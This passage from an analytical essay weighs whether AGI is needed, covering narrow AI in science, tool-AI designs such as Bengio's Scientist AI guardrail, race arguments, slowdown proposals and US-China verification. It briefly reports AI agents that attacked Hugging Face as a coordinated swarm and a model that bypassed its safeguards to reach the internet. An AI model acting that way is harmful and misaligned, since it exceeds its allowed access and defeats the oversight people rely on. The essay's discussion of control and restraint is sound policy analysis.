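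### What narrower tools have achieved

Working out a protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the sequence of the protein's building blocks. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those known to science. TIME calls AlphaFold "almost hopelessly narrow" because it cannot carry out research or make its own breakthroughs, but biologists can do the research, and AlphaFold saves them a slow and expensive step.

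Narrow AI has also found possible drugs. In 2020 researchers at MIT trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules to recognise which ones stop bacteria from growing, then had it search a library of about 6,000 compounds. It picked out one they named halicin, which cleared mice of an infection that no known antibiotic could treat. Finding a promising molecule is an early step, however, and human trials take years even when AI finds the molecule.

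Results in energy are more mixed. In 2022, DeepMind and a Swiss laboratory showed that a learning program could control the magnets that hold plasma in place inside an experimental fusion reactor. Two years later, a team led from Princeton used AI to predict one kind of instability 300 milliseconds ahead, early enough to prevent it, but nobody has built a fusion power station yet. In 2023, DeepMind announced 2.2 million new crystal structures and predicted that about 380,000 of them were stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that the list contained compounds that were new, credible and useful. A more general system might help by working out which candidates are worth making.

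The world can already produce a lot of clean energy without fusion. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the cost of electricity from new solar farms fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. The research group Ember found that low-carbon sources produced about 41% of the world's electricity in 2024.

In a June 2025 interview for WIRED, the journalist Steven Levy suggested to Hassabis that climate policy lacks resolve rather than answers. Hassabis agreed, but hoped that abundance would change how people behave. Solar power gives that hope some support, because many people who would never have made a sacrifice for the climate bought panels once they were cheap. But subsidies and mass production lowered the price, without AGI. Levy's remark also needs qualifying, because the International Energy Agency estimated in 2023 that about 35% of the emissions cuts needed to reach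 net zero by 2050 would have to come from technologies not yet on the market. AGI could help develop them, but so could ordinary research, which had brought the share down from almost half in two years.

Design can account for very little of the time it takes to make a vaccine, as it did with Covid. Moderna settled on its vaccine's design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until December. An AGI that designed the same vaccine instantly would have saved two days, while faster trials and spare factories would have saved months.

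Some defences work even against new germs. In a 2022 experiment, far-ultraviolet lamps inactivated 98% of airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber within five minutes. Companies that make DNA to order can also refuse to supply dangerous sequences. Microsoft researchers reported in 2025 that AI design tools could disguise toxins so that screening software missed many of them, but after an update the software caught about 97% of those most likely to work. The remaining 3% could still be deadly, and many governments don't require companies to screen orders.

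Arms control has eliminated most of the nuclear warheads of the 1980s. Under one agreement, Russia diluted uranium from the equivalent of about 20,000 warheads and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel, which for years supplied about a tenth of American electricity. This progress has stalled. The governments involved know how to dismantle warheads but don't trust each other enough to agree to do it, and it's hard to see how a more intelligent machine would create that trust.

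None of these tools fully removes the danger it targets, so AGI could still add some protection. It would help most where researchers lack ideas, and much less where trials, money or politics cause the delay.

### Designs that stop short of AGI

Some researchers want the benefits of very capable AI without building a single system that can do everything. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that developers build many separate AI services, each of which does a limited job and then stops. To make a vaccine, one service might analyse the virus, another propose designs and a third plan the trial, with people deciding what to pass from one to the next. Other services could design better services. Together they could eventually do whatever an AGI could, but none would need a long-term goal of its own.

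The attack on Hugging Face shows that dividing work among many systems is not enough if they can communicate and act without permission. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes OpenAI's agents as acting like a "fanatically devoted collective". However, those agents were much more general than Drexler's services, and nobody had given them narrow jobs with people in between.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues go further in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposing a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals and would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the evidence, and another would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities instead of a single confident answer. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

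A Scientist AI could help researchers directly. It could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating how likely each proposed action was to cause serious harm and blocking any action above a limit. The limit would have to be very low. If it were 1 in 10,000, and an agent took 10,000 actions that each just passed, the chance of at least one serious harm would be:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

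This is a worst case, because most actions would be far safer than the limit. It assumes that the risks are independent and that the estimates are right.

A Scientist AI's lack of goals offers limited protection, because someone could ask it which action would best achieve some aim, take that action, report the result and ask again. A short program could automate these steps, and the program and the AI together would then be an agent. Bengio's design therefore still needs rules about who can use it and what they can connect it to.

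The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, would write such rules into law. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous and fairly intelligent but not general, while a chatbot that only answers questions is general and intelligent but not autonomous. Aguirre would allow systems that are strong in one or two of these properties, with more safeguards for two, but would not let developers build systems that are strong in all three.

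He proposes capping the training of any model at 10²⁷ calculations and limiting how fast it can run. Developers of systems that combined the three properties would also face strict liability, so they would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been careless.

An advantage of the cap is that inspectors can measure computing power more easily than intelligence. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the amount needed to reach a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. After four years at that rate, a developer would need only 1/64 as much to train an equally good model, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap.

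### Would AGI win in the market anyway?

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) gives the main economic objection to such designs. A system that only advises has to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it, whereas an agent can act immediately. An agent can also choose which experiments to run and which information to look for, so it may become better at thinking as well as faster at acting. On this argument, companies that keep people in the loop will lose customers to competitors that let agents act on their own.

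Good evidence supports this. When experts in the GDPval trial had to check all of GPT-5's work, they saved hardly any time. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, credits "strong agentic capabilities" with making today's models useful for general purposes, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. The best models of late 2026 already combine Aguirre's three properties to a considerable degree.

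But the products that sell best don't always protect people best. A laboratory that wants a list of promising antibiotics loses little by having a chemist read the list. Customers also don't pay for the risk that a product imposes on everyone else. In a hypothetical case, if an autonomous system would earn its developer $2 billion but had a 1% chance of causing $300 billion of damage, the expected damage would be $3 billion. Society would be better off without the system, even though the developer would profit from it.

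Strict liability would change the developer's decision only if the developer could pay for the damage. A company worth $50 billion can lose at most $50 billion, so a 1% chance of disaster gives it an expected loss of only $0.5 billion, and it would still go ahead. For damage on this scale, the law would have to require enormous insurance or ban the system.

Governments have banned profitable products before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out nearly all the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That was easier than banning AGI would be, because manufacturers soon had good substitutes and a country that cheated gained very little, whereas one that secretly built AGI might expect to gain a great deal.

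### "Someone other than Google"

The argument that rivals will build AGI anyway is older than most of the companies that now use it. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit.

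Anthropic's founders relied on a similar argument. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei says that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or put AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers", while building it too fast would be reckless. The founders meant Anthropic to be a middle way between not building AI and building it too fast.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says his "Race to the Top" relies on setting an example, not on rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For instance, he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

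thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is running two races at once and induces others to join both. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, he argues, this is a bad trade. The history supports part of his objection. Fear of Google led to OpenAI, and people who left OpenAI then founded Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. Musk, another of its founders, started xAI. Each new company could say that it was more responsible than the last, but each also gave the others another competitor to worry about.

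The argument about rival countries is similar. Anthropic said in a statement on the Paris AI summit that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian countries cannot use it to dominate the world militarily. In a later paper on where American and Chinese AI might stand in 2028, Anthropic called computing power the most important ingredient in AI development and urged democracies not to waste their advantage in it. The paper cites an estimate that Huawei's total computing capacity would be 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

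The United States' large advantage in chips has not guaranteed it a long lead in AI models. In written answers published by the U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic said that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six. Anthropic argues that Chinese labs stay close partly by smuggling chips and renting American computing power through data centres abroad.

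The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the idea behind this competition, that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. A lead helps safety only if the leader uses it to work on safety. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were unsafe even though they came from a leading lab in a democracy.

### When does a rival make AGI necessary?

The two arguments from rivalry are that responsible builders must reach AGI first, and that they need it for defence even if they come second. Amodei makes a version of the defensive argument when he writes that AI, pointed in the right direction, will be among the best tools against AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, made a similar case in November, when he called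 America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

In both arguments, AGI is necessary only because someone else is building it. To illustrate the consequences, this invented example gives humanity's chance of survival depending on what a careful builder and a careless rival do.

| | Rival builds AGI | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Careful builder also builds | 82% | 88% |
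| Careful builder holds back | 75% | 93% |

If the rival is going to build AGI, the careful builder should too, because that raises the chance of survival from 75% to 82%. If the rival holds back, building lowers the chance from 93% to 88%. Survival is most likely when both hold back, and a careful builder who was sure the rival would hold back would have no reason to build AGI.

A builder who is unsure has to estimate q, the probability that the rival will build AGI. Building is better if:

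82q + 88(1 − q) > 75q + 93(1 − q)

This is true when q is above about 42%. So in this example the careful builder should go ahead if there is a 50% chance that the rival will, provided the decision doesn't affect the rival.

The careful builder's choice probably affects the rival's. Suppose the rival has a 50% chance of building AGI if the careful builder holds back, but a 90% chance if the careful builder goes ahead. Humanity then has an 84% chance of survival if the careful builder holds back and an 82.6% chance if it goes ahead. The rival might build AGI anyway, as the careful builder said, but the careful builder was wrong to treat that decision as fixed.

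Companies and governments also care about more than survival. A lab that would earn a fortune from AGI, or a government that would gain military power, may prefer to build it even if its rivals hold back. Rivals therefore have reason to suspect each other, and they need a way to check that promises are being kept.

Whether a defender needs AGI also depends on the attack. A specialised program might find and fix software flaws before an attacker uses them, but it might not stop a swarm of general agents that changed tactics every few minutes. Defending against a rival's AGI could therefore require an equally capable system, although a world with two AGIs in conflict would not obviously be safer than a world with one.

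### The calls to hold back

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Its signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The statement covers only superintelligence, so it would allow an AGI about as able as a person, even if that AGI could quickly build something better.

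The 1,386 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter from employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but argued that the world has no means of slowing the whole frontier even if it decides that it must. One signatory added that this would work only internationally, and that a bad version could make things worse.

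The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also argues for "building the brakes" now. It argues that if people who call restraint unrealistic admit that humanity might need it to survive, then refusing to prepare for it amounts to planning to die in that case. This is a strong argument for having the option to stop, whether or not one favors using it today.

Amodei asked for an actual slowdown on 12 September. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan had three steps:

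1. Every frontier company lets independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. He says researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He still rejects a complete halt and said in November that stopping would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

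*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. Altman agreed with Amodei almost at once, and Musk supported him too. But Mark Zuckerberg suggested a few days later that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay its Muse model for safety reasons. Trump wanted to preserve America's lead and was reluctant to add new guardrails, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

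In November, Wang challenged the assumption behind the argument from rivalry, that superintelligence is inevitable. Two days after a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was announced, he wrote that superintelligence was "arriving" and that people's choices over the next year would have great consequences. He found it hard to imagine humanity controlling AI that improved itself without limits or was a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He criticised as "lazy" the industry's belief that superintelligence is bound to come and that the only problem is how to make it safely. In a later post, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he wrote that "this path is not inevitable". He added that Zuckerberg had called on all labs to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve people, and not for AI that improves itself.

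Wang leads a laboratory with superintelligence in its name, so it is more surprising when he denies that superintelligence is inevitable than when a campaigner does. But The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* points out that he does not say whether Meta is on the "default path" he wants the industry to leave. If leaders say superintelligence is not inevitable but keep building it, their rivals have little reason to believe them.

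### How much have the companies slowed?

By early December 2026 the companies had done more than write essays, though much less than the danger they describe would seem to require.

| Measure | Status | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in training and testing most of its capable models | Voluntary, in September | Temporary |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Voluntary, begun | One company |
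| Anthropic's delay in pre-training its next model | Voluntary, from November to January | Smaller experiments continue |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones | Voluntary and experimental | Work on safety is exempt |
| A 60- to 90-day wait for every frontier company | Proposed by Amodei | Needs a law |
| A ceiling on how far superintelligence can surpass people, raised as safety improves | Proposed by Altman and Greg Brockman | No agreed measure or penalty |
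| A permanent ban on superintelligence | Bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders | Needs a law |

OpenAI's pause came after a model bypassed its safeguards to reach the internet, and the company said the pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. That is some evidence that a lab will accept such a disadvantage. Anthropic said no incident had caused its delay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

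These delays are short compared with the year or two that Amodei wants. Even if each wait held up development for its full length, 14-day waits would add up to a year only after 26 frontier models, and 90-day waits after about four. Both companies released new frontier models in November. They describe this as moderating the pace of their work without stopping it, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report.

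OpenAI's ceiling would require measuring a model's intelligence. The company suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options, so a lower figure means better predictions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. It also doesn't indicate what a model will do with its abilities, or how much more it can do with tools and hundreds of copies of itself.

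Casar thinks slowing down is not enough and wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban would avoid relying on small delays that never add up to enough. But it would need a test for when AI becomes too powerful, and an American law would not bind a lab in China.

Other critics doubt the companies' motives. When Anthropic argued in June for having the option to pause, Manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, observed that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company taking in billions of dollars. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that suit it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI rules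 in public. A law could be good even if it benefits Anthropic, but the suspicion is still a reason for someone other than the leading labs to choose the thresholds.

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also be breaking the law, because competitors who jointly restrict output can look like a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. Congress could remove this obstacle, and Democrats will control it from January 2027. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic rules may be good, even though the final aim is an international agreement. America would then have a working system to show other countries, and its labs could no longer cite competition with each other as a reason to race.

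### Could the United States and China check each other?

A report on pausing AI, summarised by Fudan University, concludes that one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less than a joint pause, because it would fall behind while its competitors carried on. Any useful pause would need leading labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification.

Verifying a ban would be difficult but probably not hopeless. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that use as much electricity as a city. Inspectors could count the chips, and satellites could look for undeclared sites. It would be harder to tell what the chips in a declared data centre were doing, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or serve millions of harmless requests. Copying a finished model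 would also be much harder to stop than training a new one. Improvements in training methods would make smaller, less visible data centres more dangerous every year, so this kind of verification might support a ban for years, but not permanently.

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. In September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting serious AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

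An incident channel could keep one country from mistaking an escaped AI system for an attack by the other. The military agreement could make an accidental war less likely, but nobody has explained how either country would check that a human was making the decision. Neither measure limits how capable a model can become.

At the same meeting, Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump told the wider summit that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). So the claim that America must race because China will never agree to restraint is untested. Xi risked little by saying this, and a government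 that is behind would obviously benefit from slowing the country ahead. But the United States could find out whether he means it by proposing a limit that both sides can check.

American policy on chips makes such a proposal harder for China to accept. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Amodei wants Washington to seek coordination with China while keeping export controls in place. The controls limit how much computing power inspectors would have to track in China, and they give America time to slow down without losing its lead. For Beijing, though, an agreement to stop AI development at its current level would make that lead permanent. China would have more reason to sign if it got something in return, such as a share in the medical and scientific benefits of American AI or a gradual easing of the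 controls as inspections proved reliable.

By the start of December, Trump and Xi had announced no agreement that would stop a company in either country from building AGI. They were due to meet again in the middle of that month at the G20 summit in Miami.
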